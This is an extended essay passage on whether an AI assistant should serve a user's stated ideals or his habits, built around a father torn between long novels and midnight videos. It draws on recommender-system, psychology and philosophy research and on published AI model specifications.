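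In *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023), Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues argue that algorithms confuse revealed preferences with "normative" ones, meaning what people would rationally prefer. Netflix users, for example, tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow ones that the algorithm recommends. Paying Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks reduced their use afterward by 22 percent, which suggests that some of their earlier use had been habit.

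Circumstances can also change a choice when nobody is being tempted. Morewedge and colleagues imagine workers who save more for retirement when the money comes out of future raises than when it comes out of their present income. An algorithm trained on the first arrangement would infer that people like to save, and one trained on the second would infer that they do not. Default settings can have a similar effect. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites an internal Meta document on a setting that hides the number of "likes" on posts. When the setting was off by default, 0.72 percent of people turned it on, compared with 35 percent who left it on when it was on by default.

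Even so, Morewedge and colleagues reject the idea of replacing behavior with stated preferences. People often know that they like the nachos better without knowing why, so their explanations are unreliable. Ellis and Huang's participants seem to have had the same trouble. Morewedge and colleagues recommend combining the two and observing behavior over longer periods. They also suggest training algorithms on people in better states, such as safer drivers or happier users. Someone would then have to decide which states are better, and avoiding that decision was a main reason for deferring to choices.

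### Correcting for bias and watching slower choices

People who favor going by conduct can accept most of these objections and still learn from behavior, for instance by building people's biases into the system's model of its users. One of the researchers behind *Recommendation and Temptation* once rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for nearly four hours, and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there were fewer alternatives.

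Anwar and colleagues therefore score each item for each user on enrichment (u), which is its real value to that user, and temptation (v), which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest λu + (1 − λ)v, where λ is the weight he gives to enrichment. When he rates the item afterward, he gives enrichment more weight, because rating involves more reflection. The system can then estimate both scores by comparing what people choose with how they rate it.

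The system recommends whatever is likely to enrich the user most, given what he might do instead. Someone about to gamble online would probably ignore a lecture on language models, so the system might suggest an entertaining science show. A student avoiding exam preparation might get the lecture, because he may then go back to work.

In simulations, this method beat systems that followed either clicks or ratings. When the alternatives off the platform were more tempting and less enriching, following clicks did better than following ratings because it kept users away from something worse. But the simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumes, and even a test with real film ratings used simulated choices. The method also needs ratings and a survey about what people do off the platform to correct the evidence from their behavior.

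Another reply is that some choices deserve more weight than others. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) propose judging content by whether users come back. The researchers, who worked at Meta, assume that moreish content makes another visit more likely only for a short time, while useful content has a lasting effect, so a system could tell them apart by studying when people return. They tested the method only on synthetic data, where it worked. They also left out the case that worries critics most, long-term addiction, in which someone may keep returning whatever his visits are like.

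Platforms' own experience gives the idea some support. Cunningham and colleagues drew on a workshop with practitioners from seven large platforms. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-like, viewing time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group. Facebook did roughly the reverse when it removed some measures of quality from the ranking for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. The short-term effect of a change on people's behavior can thus be the opposite of its long-term effect.

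The same practitioners reported that users assigned to mostly chronological feeds spent less time on the platforms and came back less often, even after months or years. This suggests that ranking by engagement serves more than impulse. However, the ranked feeds used for comparison also took quality into account, and people can come back out of habit.

Setting a limit is another slow choice. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform should worry if more users ask for break reminders as engagement rises, or if many leave as soon as a break interrupts them. Such signals are informative but scarce. On most platforms, only a few percent of users use the controls over what they see, and Meta's research found that young users felt overwhelmed by trying to change their notification settings. Users who have set no limits may be content with how much time they spend on the platform, or they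 may never have found the settings.

Behavior alone also does not explain why slow choices should count for more than quick ones. If the father sets a midnight limit on his video app and overrides it at five past twelve, he has made two choices. Giving more weight to choices that require a sacrifice helps a little, because canceling a subscription means giving something up and letting the next video play does not. But overriding a limit takes some effort too. To favor the limit, someone who goes by what people do has to say that some of the father's choices express what he wants better than others, which is close to what Watson said about the judgments people make in a cool moment.

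### Going by the father's choices

On this view, the assistant should treat the father's remark about long books as a prediction of what he will choose, and test it. At ten o'clock it could offer the novel and the videos side by side, with autoplay off, so that neither is the default. It should also notice what he picks on Saturday mornings, when he is less tired. Canceling a streaming service or deleting a video app should count for more than another hour of midnight viewing, but reinstalling the app a week later should count too.

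It should judge his attentiveness by what he does when he could be with his children, such as whether he accepts meetings at six that he could decline or leaves work early for a school play.

If he keeps choosing videos under these conditions and never tries to cut down, the assistant should queue them and stop offering the novel. The assistant may be misjudging a man who is just exhausted this year, but he can correct it any evening by opening the book.

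## The case that no part of the self is the true one

People who judge what the father wants by his ideals and people who judge it by his choices both treat one part of him as the best guide. Other psychologists and philosophers deny that any part of a person is a better guide than the rest. On their view, praising long books and watching videos at midnight are equally part of who the father is, and people who call one of them "the real him" are mostly saying which one they prefer.

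### The argument against a true self

After reviewing the experiments on how people think about the true self, Strohminger and colleagues argue that nobody has one, and they give two reasons.

First, what counts as the true self depends on the values of the person judging. Liberals and conservatives disagree about it in line with their politics. Personality also matters. When judging whether someone is still the same person, people who score above average on a measure of psychopathy do not treat morality as the most important trait, while people with very low scores give it special weight.

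The second reason is that no behavior can refute a claim about the true self. A man can be cruel for decades, and people may still say he is good deep down. Nobody has observed this goodness, which Strohminger and colleagues call "a hopeful phantasm." They conclude that the true self cannot be a scientific concept, meaning one that describes how the mind works, although it may be a useful fiction.

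They reject the claim that certain parts of a person are especially authentic and can stay hidden indefinitely. They do not deny that people have lasting desires, or that some desires matter more to people than others.

The second reason is somewhat overstated as a description of what people believe. Lee and Feldman's participants often attributed changes for the worse to the true self, so bad behavior affects these judgments. People also don't always believe in a single good core. Strohminger and colleagues mention a man who approves of same-sex couples on principle but finds them repulsive, and many participants attributed both his principle and his revulsion to his true self. But people's beliefs about the true self could respond to evidence even if no true self exists.

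### Whether disagreement shows that there is no fact

Sparby, Edelhäuser and Weger (2019), in *The True Self. Critique, Nature, and Method*, reply that people can be wrong about their true selves, as they can about their wealth. A man who claims to be rich but has no money is mistaken, and his mistake does not make wealth a matter of opinion. Likewise, people with different values could disagree about someone's true self because some of them are wrong.

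Disagreement about the true self doesn't show that there isn't one. But judgments that vary with the judge's values are poor evidence about the person being judged, even if there is a fact to be right about. Nobody has found anything that would settle an argument about the true self the way a bank statement can settle one about money. People therefore have grounds to distrust their own impressions of a true self.

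The International Cognition & Culture Institute's *Is there really no such thing as the true self?* suggests that "true self" might refer to the desires that make someone's life meaningful, whatever else people wrongly believe about it. The Vikings wrongly thought that Thor threw lightning bolts, but their word for lightning still referred to something real. Researchers could look for these meaningful desires by asking people directly or by recording what they regret when they are dying. Bronnie Ware, an Australian nurse, reported that her dying patients commonly regretted working too much and spending too little time with friends and family.

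The commentary also explains why observers rely on their own values. People who know little about a stranger's deepest concerns may reasonably guess that those concerns resemble their own. If that is what observers are doing, their guess should change when they learn more. Yet Earp and colleagues' participants gave a man's sincere wish to become worse less weight than their own moral judgment. According to the commentary, people often misunderstand what matters to them. That may be true, but it again makes the claim hard to refute.

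One nurse's recollections are weak evidence. A dying man no longer has to earn a living, so he may undervalue the work that paid for his children's education. His regrets are also value reports, and they may describe the person he wishes he had been, which is his ideal self. A study of what makes life meaningful would be worthwhile, but researchers would not need to call its findings the true self.

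### A method for finding the true self

Sparby and colleagues reply to the second reason that scientists often make hidden things visible, for example with microscopes. Some things also take time to appear. The meaning of a sentence emerges over many words, and no single word contains all of it. If the true self is like that, a researcher who measured people at one moment would miss it. It would be better to study long stretches of people's lives, including the lives of people who behaved terribly and then changed.

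They first defend the idea that almost everyone has a capacity for good, since nearly everyone does something kind. But they admit that one could posit a capacity for evil just as easily. They therefore settle on a more abstract idea, in which the true self is whatever unites a person's life, good and bad acts included. They propose that small groups of researchers study it in themselves and compare notes, in five steps:

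1. They consider different accounts of what a true self might be, and imagine possible futures for themselves.
2. They recall important events in which they felt that they lived up to their true selves or failed to.
3. They consider their present traits and roles, and imagine changing each one until they no longer feel like the same person.
4. For several weeks, they notice when they feel more or less at one with themselves.
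5. They act on the true self as they now understand it, and pay attention to how that feels.

This method relies heavily on the feeling of authenticity, and people feel more authentic when they like how they are behaving, so researchers who followed the five steps might conclude that their true selves were good whether or not they were. Even if the method worked, it would not help the assistant much. A true self that unites everything in the father's life includes both his books and his videos, so it gives no reason to serve one over the other.

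### What "authentic" can mean

People disagree partly because they define "authentic" differently. Huang, Sedikides and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Authenticity*, contrast two traditional definitions, accuracy and consistency, with a newer one that treats authenticity as an inflated view of oneself. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, defend a compromise between philosophers who think people discover who they are and those who think people create it. Their compromise is based on coherence, meaning how well someone's lasting values and rational beliefs fit together.

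| Authenticity as | The father is authentic when |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | He sees himself as he is, unread books included |
| Consistency | He behaves the same way in different situations |
| Favorability | He thinks well of himself |
| Discovery | He lives by a nature that he already has |
| Creation | He lives as the person he has chosen to be |
| Coherence | He acts on lasting values that fit with his others |

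The same evening can be authentic under one of these definitions and inauthentic under another. If the father watches videos every night, watching them again is consistent, but it may not fit the values he has chosen. If he also admits that he hardly reads, he is authentic in the sense of accuracy, whatever he does that night. A developer's promise to help users "be authentic" therefore means very little unless the developer says which definition applies.

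The coherence account does not require a hidden self. Pugh and colleagues use it to explain Scrooge's change without assuming that he was generous all along. The ghosts show him that he will die alone and despised, and he already cares about that, so he can understand his change in terms of a value he held before it. Similarly, the father might give up midnight videos because he sees that they make him irritable with his children, without anyone having to decide which habit was the real him.

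### Feeling authentic when there may be nothing to track

People who feel authentic tend to be happier, less anxious and more satisfied with their relationships, according to *Understanding the Relationship Between Perceived Authenticity and Well-Being* (Rivera, Christy and colleagues, 2019). Measures of how consistently people behave are much less reliably related to well-being. Feeling authentic may therefore matter even if the feeling does not correspond to anything.

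Feeling authentic might just be feeling good about oneself. In one study, a standard measure of authenticity correlated .64 with self-esteem, so the two shared about 41 percent of their variation. But Rivera and colleagues cite other research in which people who felt they knew their true selves also tended to find life more meaningful, even after the researchers accounted for mood and self-esteem.

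If people have true selves, they might have to actually follow them to be satisfied with their decisions, just as a hungry person needs a real hamburger. If they don't, believing that they are following their true selves might be enough. Experiments on past decisions support the second explanation. When researchers changed how well people thought they knew their true selves, or how much they thought they had relied on them, their satisfaction with decisions they had already made changed too. The decisions were the same, so the difference must have come from how people saw them.

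Rivera and colleagues suggest this happens because people share a theory about how to live well, in which the true self is a good guide. In one study, participants rated how likely various guides were to lead to satisfying decisions.

| Guide | Average rating (out of 7) |
|---|---|
| True self | 5.89 |
| Future self | 5.88 |
| Rational thinking | 5.80 |
| Ideal self | 5.48 |
| Everyday self | 5.08 |
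| Ought self | 4.65 |

The participants trusted the ideal self more than the everyday self, which is roughly what the father's logs record. In China and South Korea, people rated the ideal self highest and the true self second. These ratings show what people believe about decisions, and the belief may be wrong. In another experiment, people decided how to spend their free time on a particular day. Researchers told some to follow their true selves and others to think rationally, and the two groups ended up equally satisfied.

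Rivera and colleagues suspect that real self-expression and mere belief both contribute to the feeling, and they do not claim that true selves are fictional. But if belief alone can make someone more satisfied with a choice, the father's satisfaction is weak evidence that his assistant has found his true self. A company could exploit this by telling him that whatever its software picked was "so you."

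### Huckleberry Finn and the whole self

The philosophical version of the argument concerns praise and blame. In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) reject the view, associated with Frankfurt, that an action is someone's own only if it comes from the part of them that reflects and endorses. Their main example is Huckleberry Finn.

*Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (Clarke, 2020) retells the scene. Huck, a white boy of 13 or 14, is drifting down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck accepts the morality of the slave-owning society he grew up in, and his conscience torments him for helping Jim run away from his owner, so he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Two armed slave hunters stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth but cannot, and says the man is white. Afterward he thinks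 he has done wrong because he was too weak to do right.

A helper who served Huck's considered judgment would have helped him turn Jim in. Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* uses the case to show that sympathy can be a better guide than a bad morality. Arpaly later gave Huck more credit, arguing that he has come to see Jim as a person like himself, though he has never put the thought into words, and that he deserves praise for acting on it.

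Arpaly and Schroeder propose replacing the true self with the "whole self." On their theory, people deserve more praise or blame for an action when its motives are well integrated into their personality, meaning that the motives are deep and do not conflict with other deep motives. Neither reason nor appetite has special authority. Because integration is a matter of degree, the theory doesn't need a border between the true self and everything else.

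In Higgins's terms, Huck fails to do what he believes is his duty, so the example is about the ought self. But people can also act well by failing to live up to an ideal. Rudy-Hiller, in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, describes another of Arpaly's examples, a young fan of the writer Ayn Rand who praises selfishness as a virtue but regularly acts generously. An assistant that helped this person live up to that ideal would make them a worse person.

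Clarke objects that Huck's conduct is not as good as philosophers suppose. Later in the novel, slave hunters capture Jim, and Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer spend three weeks turning the rescue into a game. They hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth, and they fill his cabin with rats and snakes. Huck shows no sympathy. Clarke concludes that feelings are an unreliable check on bad principles and people need to think consciously about what is right. This is a good objection to trusting Huck's impulses in general, but it doesn't support his declared principles, which would have sent Jim back to slavery.

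Rudy-Hiller raises a problem for locating Huck's true self in his feelings instead of his principles. Huck would have deserved blame if he had overcome his reluctance and turned Jim in, even if doing so went against everything he most deeply cared about. Rudy-Hiller recommends that philosophers stop talking about real selves when they discuss responsibility.

This shows that ideals do not always deserve priority, but it doesn't directly settle what an assistant should do, because praising or blaming people is different from helping them. To say that Huck's conduct was better than his principles, readers also have to judge that slavery is wrong. A reader who approved of slavery would presumably take Huck's conscience to be his true self. Those who think he was right to protect Jim can defend him by pointing to what would have happened to Jim, without a theory of who Huck really is. The father's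 free hour is harder to settle this way, because his choice between a novel and videos mostly affects himself.

### Patients whose wishes change with treatment

Doctors sometimes have to decide which of a patient's conflicting wishes to honor. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses to part of the brain. The treatment often works well for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, but a few patients have become much more impulsive or felt alienated from themselves. Others say it has let them be who they really are.

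Pugh and colleagues compare two kinds of side effect. In one case, a 70-year-old man with Parkinson's disease developed sexual urges he could not control. Once he was satisfied, he went back to normal and realized he had not wanted to behave that way. The treatment had changed his urges but not his values, so he could still judge whether it was worth continuing.

The other side effect is apathy. A patient who becomes apathetic may want to continue the treatment because he no longer cares about what he has lost. Pugh and colleagues think doctors should give this wish less weight, especially if he says something different when the stimulation is off, because the treatment has affected the values he would use to judge it. They recommend asking patients to reflect on the changes over time, both with the stimulation on and with it off.

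The father at midnight could be in either position. He may be watching videos while wishing he would stop, or his judgment may have shifted for the evening, as Watson thought some desires can make it do. Doctors can switch the stimulation off and compare, but an assistant has no way to see how the father would spend the same free hour if he were rested.

Coherence is also not enough to settle the hardest cases. Pugh and colleagues consider patients with anorexia nervosa, for which deep brain stimulation is an experimental treatment. Some patients may have two coherent sets of values, one of which includes staying extremely thin. Pugh and colleagues admit that their account offers no easy way to choose between them.

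Two other philosophers, Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill, suggest a rule for such cases. If one set of the patient's values falls within the range that people commonly accept as reasonable and the other falls well outside it, doctors have some reason to think the first belongs to the true self. Pugh and colleagues see the appeal of a clear rule but object that other people's values are a strange test of who someone is. They warn that the rule could bring in paternalism "via the back door," because doctors would be doing what they thought best for the patient while claiming to respect what the patient really wanted.

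Doctors may sometimes be right to do what they think best for a patient whose life is in danger. When they do, they should defend the decision on those grounds, so that others can ask whether the treatment will help.

### Systems that claim to know the real user

A developer could make the same mistake without noticing. Suppose a company wants its assistant to serve users' "authentic" desires and hires people to label which desires those are. The labelers' own values would probably shape their answers, and a model trained on those answers would learn the same values. If the company admired hard work, its instructions might lead labelers to mark a father's desire to work as his authentic one. He would see the assistant's confident statement about him but not the values behind it.

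Such a statement is also hard for him to dispute. If the assistant tells him that he would be happier reading, he can answer that he tried it and was not. But his disagreement with the claim that the real him wants to read can count as more evidence that he is out of touch with himself. Sparby and colleagues, who do believe in a true self, recognize a political form of this danger. They note that when a totalitarian state prescribes what people's true selves are, the result may be a false self, because someone else has determined it.

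### Ten o'clock without a true self

On this view, the assistant should treat both wishes as the father's own and stop asking which one reflects his true self. It can still distinguish between them by asking how long he has had each wish, what else in his life it is connected to, and what he would lose by giving it up. The answers might surprise a designer who assumed that videos were trivial. For example, the father may send the funny ones to his brother, and that may be most of the contact they have.

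Sebo (2014) argues in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* that someone can rationally do what he thinks is best for "part of me" while believing something else would be best for "me" as a whole. The father might watch videos for the sake of the exhausted part of him, while believing a novel would be better for him overall. An assistant could respect both thoughts by offering a few videos and then a chapter, or by saving the novel for Saturday mornings.

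That is a reasonable compromise, but the view does not explain why it is the right one. Dividing the hour equally assumes that the two wishes deserve equal weight, which needs as much defense as preferring one of them. Giving more weight to the wish that fits better with the rest of his life is again a kind of ranking, and someone has to decide how much fit is enough. The assistant cannot avoid the problem by offering no suggestion at ten o'clock, because the father will then probably open whichever app someone has designed to be easiest to reach.

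## The case for treating words and conduct as evidence and letting the person decide

If the assistant can't avoid influencing what the father does at ten o'clock, it can at least ask him beforehand how he wants to be influenced. On this fourth view, his remark about long books and his viewing history are both imperfect evidence of what he would endorse after thinking it over. The assistant should not act directly on either one, and should let him decide when they conflict.

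### Three things a system could match

An AI agent could try to match a user's stated preferences, the preferences revealed by his behavior, or the deep preferences that fit his deepest values. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe matching deep preferences as "do as I ought to, not as I say or do," but set this option aside because such preferences are the hardest to elicit. They add that if a user's deep preferences differ from both his words and his behavior, developers would have to impose standards that the system did not learn from him.

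The assistant shows the father the evidence and accepts his answer rather than trying to work out his deep preferences for itself. This distinguishes the view from the option its defenders set aside, even though what he would endorse on reflection sounds like a deep preference. His answer may still be wrong, because what he endorses after five minutes' thought may not be what he would endorse with more time and better information. Defenders accept this risk because the alternative is to rely on someone else's guess.

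The case for using both words and conduct as evidence is that they fail in different ways. A measure is valid if it measures what it is supposed to, and reliable if it gives consistent results. After reviewing research on attitudes to risk, Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that people's real behavior is a more valid guide than their hypothetical choices, and that their general descriptions of themselves are more reliable than their choices between lotteries. If the father has said the same thing for ten years, his remark may be very reliable and still be a poor measure of how he spends his evenings. His logs are a good measure of which apps he opens, but not of what kind of father he is.

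People also behave differently in different situations. Someone who buys both lottery tickets and insurance looks fond of risk in one case and averse to it in the other. AI models tend to apply instructions too broadly. "I value reading" is therefore a risky instruction to give an assistant, and the assistant would do better to ask about one kind of decision at a time.

### How the assistant would ask

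A procedure based on this view could have six steps:

1. The assistant asks the father separately what he would ideally do and what he thinks he actually does.
2. It shows him his answers next to the record and asks what the record leaves out.
3. It asks which should govern this kind of decision, his ideal or his habit.
4. It asks how long the arrangement should last.
5. It makes the arrangement easy to reverse.
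6. When the time is up, it asks him whether to continue.

Suppose the assistant asks the father one Saturday morning about his last 20 weekday evenings. He says he would have liked to read on ten of them, but his reading app shows that he read on one. His estimate of how often he read and his response to the app's record help to distinguish the four interpretations of his original remark.

| Evenings he says he read | His response to the record | Most likely reading |
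|---|---|---|
| 4 | He explains that he reads a paperback in bed | His report is accurate |
| 4 | He is surprised that it shows only one | He was sincerely mistaken |
| 1 | He already knew, and wishes it were more | He was describing an aspiration |
| 4 | He insists that it is wrong but cannot say why | He is trying to look good, or is mistaken and defensive |

Suppose he already knew. The assistant asks what it should do after ten on weekdays, and he chooses the novel on Tuesdays and Thursdays and videos on the other nights. Work messages will wait until morning. He wants to try this for four weeks, and he can switch to videos on any night with one tap, without giving a reason.

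Over the four weeks, he switches to videos on six of the eight reading nights. An assistant that put his ideals first might count the other two nights as effort and carry on, while one that went by his conduct would queue the videos. Here the assistant tells him the count and asks again. He might keep the arrangement because two evenings of reading are better than none, move it to Saturday mornings, or admit that he likes the idea of having read long books more than he likes reading them.

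This procedure still involves some choice between different parts of him. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite research showing that people often plan to wait for a better reward while both rewards are distant, then take the immediate one when the moment comes. The father may therefore make a plan on Saturday and disagree with it on Tuesday, when he is tired. A one-tap switch lets him decide on Tuesday, while a lock on the video app would hold him to Saturday's plan. The assistant could let him choose something in between, such as a ten-minute wait, but he would make that choice on Saturday too. A designer who wants to let a person decide has to pick a time to ask, and asking at a calm moment probably favors the person's ideals.

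People may also choose badly between their words and their record. Ellis and Huang's participants were not significantly better than chance at picking which of the two would predict their choices more accurately. That matters less here because the assistant is asking the father what should guide it, not which would better predict his choices. He may still base his answer on a prediction, such as that he will enjoy the novel once he starts it, but the check after four weeks gives him a chance to correct that.

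Asking also takes time. On most platforms, only a few percent of people use the controls they already have, and few would answer six questions about every choice. The procedure makes most sense for recurring conflicts that the person cares about.

### What developers tell their models to do

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. It tells Claude to consider a user's immediate desires, the goals behind them, any unstated standards, the user's right to make their own life decisions, and the user's wellbeing. It says Claude should care about the user's "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic.

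They apply reflective endorsement to people's reliance on Claude, which is acceptable if it is of a kind "that a person would endorse on reflection." Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. By the same reasoning, if the father asks for a summary of the novel he started in March, his remark about long books is a reason to check whether he would rather read the book itself.

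Askell and colleagues also warn Claude against assuming too much about what someone "really" wants, and tell it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. They distinguish care from paternalism by drawing on what people have learned about being good for one another. People generally see flattery and manipulation as corrosive, moralizing as disrespectful, and support for someone's growth as a sign of care. Claude still has a lot to judge, because a third reminder about an unread novel could be support or moralizing, depending on the person. They call the question of how much latitude to give users "frankly, a difficult one."

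OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. One of the five values in the new version is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The revision also adds guidance on using conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what people prefer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarizes part of this guidance as using a person's history without letting it override the details of a request. If the father asks for videos tonight, the AI should not offer him a novel instead because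 of something he said about books last month.

Mowshowitz quotes a passage from OpenAI that comes close to the view in this section. OpenAI rejects a model that seeks only immediate approval and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants." It says its models should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think again. For example, someone might regret sending an angry email, or recognize that a harder choice better serves their deeper commitments. The model can raise such points, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would conclude as "a decision the user has already made."

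Both companies therefore reject serving only the wish of the moment and silently overruling the user. They differ somewhat in how far a model may act on its own conclusions. Anthropic lets Claude take into account that someone's dependence on it is bad for them if Claude can reasonably infer this, even if they haven't said so. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI puts more weight on helping users reach their own conclusions, though its models raise these considerations only "when appropriate," which leaves the timing open. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The father's free hour is a difficult case because neither the novel nor the videos would clearly be a mistake.

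These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models do not always behave that way. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

### Preferences that form while someone asks about them

So far, the procedure has assumed that the father has a preference for the assistant to discover. Kanwal and Tran argue that people often form their preferences while acting, talking and answering questions. In a classic experiment they cite, people thought better of a medical treatment when researchers described how many patients survive than when they described how many die, although the odds were identical. Preferences also vary depending on whether researchers ask people to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

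Kanwal and Tran add that preferences come in layers, from momentary wants through practical goals to identity and values, and that all of these layers change over time. They conclude that an AI system should be judged partly by how it changes what people want. In their model, a person's situation at time t has three parts: the state of the world (x), the person's preferences (θ) and the person's beliefs (b). Two further things affect what comes next, namely the AI's action (a) and the design of the interaction (m):

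(x, θ, b) at time t + 1 depends on x, θ, b, a and m at time t

Offering the novel is an action, while turning off autoplay or rewording a question changes the design. More conventional models treat preferences as fixed. In this model, both actions and design can change them.

The system tries to improve the person's wellbeing within five constraints.

| Constraint | What it requires | Example for the father |
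|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The layers of preference do not stay in serious conflict | Work he does for his children's sake does not crowd them out |
| Reflective endorsement | The person approves of the period when looking back at its end | In June, he is glad of how he spent the spring |
| Bounded influence | Preferences do not move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone | He does not come to want whatever the assistant recommends |
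| Epistemic integrity | The factual beliefs behind preferences do not become less accurate | The assistant does not exaggerate the benefits of reading |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about preferences, the more it keeps options open | The assistant does not cancel his streaming subscription |

The first two constraints are not enough to prevent manipulation. Reflective endorsement depends on the preferences the person ends up with. If an assistant gradually turned the father into a man who loves short videos and finds novels pompous, he would look back on the change with approval. He would also be more coherent, because giving up an ideal ends the conflict just as living up to it does.

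Bounded influence is supposed to close this gap. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the preferences the person is expected to have with the system and those expected under some baseline, such as a system that intervenes very little. The constraint then has two parts:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + ... + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t

B is the total influence allowed, and δ is the largest distance allowed at any one time.

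Because the rule adds up the weekly distances, it counts a lasting change against the assistant every week, even if the father is glad of it. Suppose, as an invented example, that his wish to read long books would stay at 4 out of 10 without the assistant. With it, the wish rises to 5, 6 and 7 over three weeks and stays at 7. The weekly distances are 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 and so on. If B is 20, the assistant breaks the rule in week eight, when the total reaches 21, although the father's preferences have not changed since week three. A designer could raise B, but this would also allow larger manipulations that don't last as long.

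The baseline is also a problem. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline should depend on the setting. A teaching system, for example, might be compared with a human tutor. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works poorly when someone is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. In the father's case, a video app would still influence him that evening if the assistant did not.

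A stricter rule, which Kanwal and Tran take from Carroll and colleagues, would let a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences in the model. Doing nothing always passes this test, so the system would often do nothing. Kanwal and Tran want something more useful, but they present their model as a sketch. They leave open how to measure the distances and where to set the limits, and they have not tested the model on people.

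### How help with stating an ideal can change it

The hardest objection to this view is that a system that helps people state their ideals can also shape those ideals. Suppose the father says he would like to read more. The assistant suggests that he wants to be a man who reads serious literature and shows his children what sustained attention looks like. He had not thought of it that way, but he agrees because it sounds good. A month later, the assistant quotes this back to him as one of his values.

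This can happen without either of them being dishonest. In one of the interviews behind the values cards, a chatbot restated a woman's hope as something she already did. People tend to see whatever they consider good as part of who they really are, so an attractive description can easily feel like a discovery about themselves. Flattery makes this worse. If the assistant praises the father's ambition to read and ignores his remark that he enjoys silly videos, it encourages him to give more answers like the first.

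Kanwal and Tran describe several experiments in which software influenced people on a large scale. When researchers changed what 689,003 Facebook users saw in their feeds, the emotions those users expressed shifted. People who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections followed the news less, became less polarized and reported greater wellbeing. In another experiment, simple automated agents made a whole network of people more cooperative by encouraging cooperation only between certain pairs.

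These experiments show that systems can change people's moods, opinions and behavior without arguing with them. They are weaker evidence about ideals, which may be harder to change. They also mostly involve feeds and networks, not conversations. An assistant could have less influence than a feed because the father can argue with it, or more because it knows him and adapts its answers to him.

Kanwal and Tran also cite research in which generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made different people's work more alike. If assistants had the same effect on ideals, each user might be pleased with a well-phrased ideal while millions of users drifted toward similar ones. Asking each user whether he endorsed his ideal would not reveal this convergence.

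Defenders can reply that parents, teachers and friends shape ideals too, and Kanwal and Tran regard influence as natural and unavoidable. In their earlier research, students based some preferences about education on mistaken theories of how people learn, and those preferences changed when the students learned the facts. Few people would call that manipulation. But the students could check what they were told, whereas the father would find it much harder to check whether he would have thought of "sustained attention" on his own. In addition, a friend who likes serious literature influences only a few people, and has no company behind him that might profit from what they come to want.

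A developer can limit the problem but not remove it. The assistant could record the father's first answer in his own words before it suggests any others. When it checks back, it could ask the question again before reminding him of his earlier answer. If he describes a different ideal each time, the assistant should not treat the most eloquent version as the real one.

### When people reject the evidence

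The procedure also depends on people accepting what the record shows, and they may not. Mata and Vaz, in *Self-other differences in the perceived authenticity of attitudes expressed toward social groups*, review research showing that people question whether evidence of their own prejudice is relevant or valid, or avoid it altogether. In one study, people thought a favorable result on a test of unconscious bias was more valid when it was their own than when it was someone else's, and an unfavorable result less valid.

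Learning that one watches too many videos is probably less threatening than learning that one is prejudiced, but learning that one neglects one's children may be at least as threatening. The employees who compared their self-ratings with software scores of their workplace messages kept their own rating far more often than they adopted the software's. Some of them may have been right to, which makes it hard to tell defensiveness from a correct objection.

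The assistant could ask the father what his log would miss before showing him what is in it. He would then judge how good a measure the log is before knowing whether its contents reflect well on him. The assistant could also give him a plain count and let him decide what it means. Neither step would help someone who refuses to look, which people have the right to do.

Mata and Vaz's own experiment raises a different problem. They asked 216 people for their attitudes toward ten social groups, such as homeless people and terrorists. Participants answered once as fast as they could and once with as much time as they wanted. They then judged how authentic each answer was, meaning how well it reflected a true attitude and predicted behavior. Half knew the answers were their own. The other half also judged their own answers, but the researchers presented them as the most common answers from previous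 participants.

Participants thought their own slow answers were more authentic than their fast ones, but they made no such distinction when they believed the answers came from other people. If people judge their habits in the same way, the father will tend to favor his considered praise of long books over his impulsive viewing because he is judging himself. Asking him which should govern would then not be neutral. The assistant could ask what it should do for another man with the same answers and the same log, but the father might recommend a stricter life for that man than he would accept for himself.

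### When people agree to whatever the assistant proposes

The father may instead accept too much. If the assistant asks, "Should I protect your reading time?" he will probably say yes. If it asks, "Should I leave your evenings alone?" he may say yes to that too. Survey researchers have long known that the wording and order of questions affect people's answers, and Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking about a preference influences it.

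The check after four weeks could have the same problem. People often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak or uncertain. They also tend to persist with things they have put effort into, even when stopping would be better. The father may therefore approve of his reading nights partly because he chose them, and the assistant could mistake his approval for evidence that it had understood him correctly.

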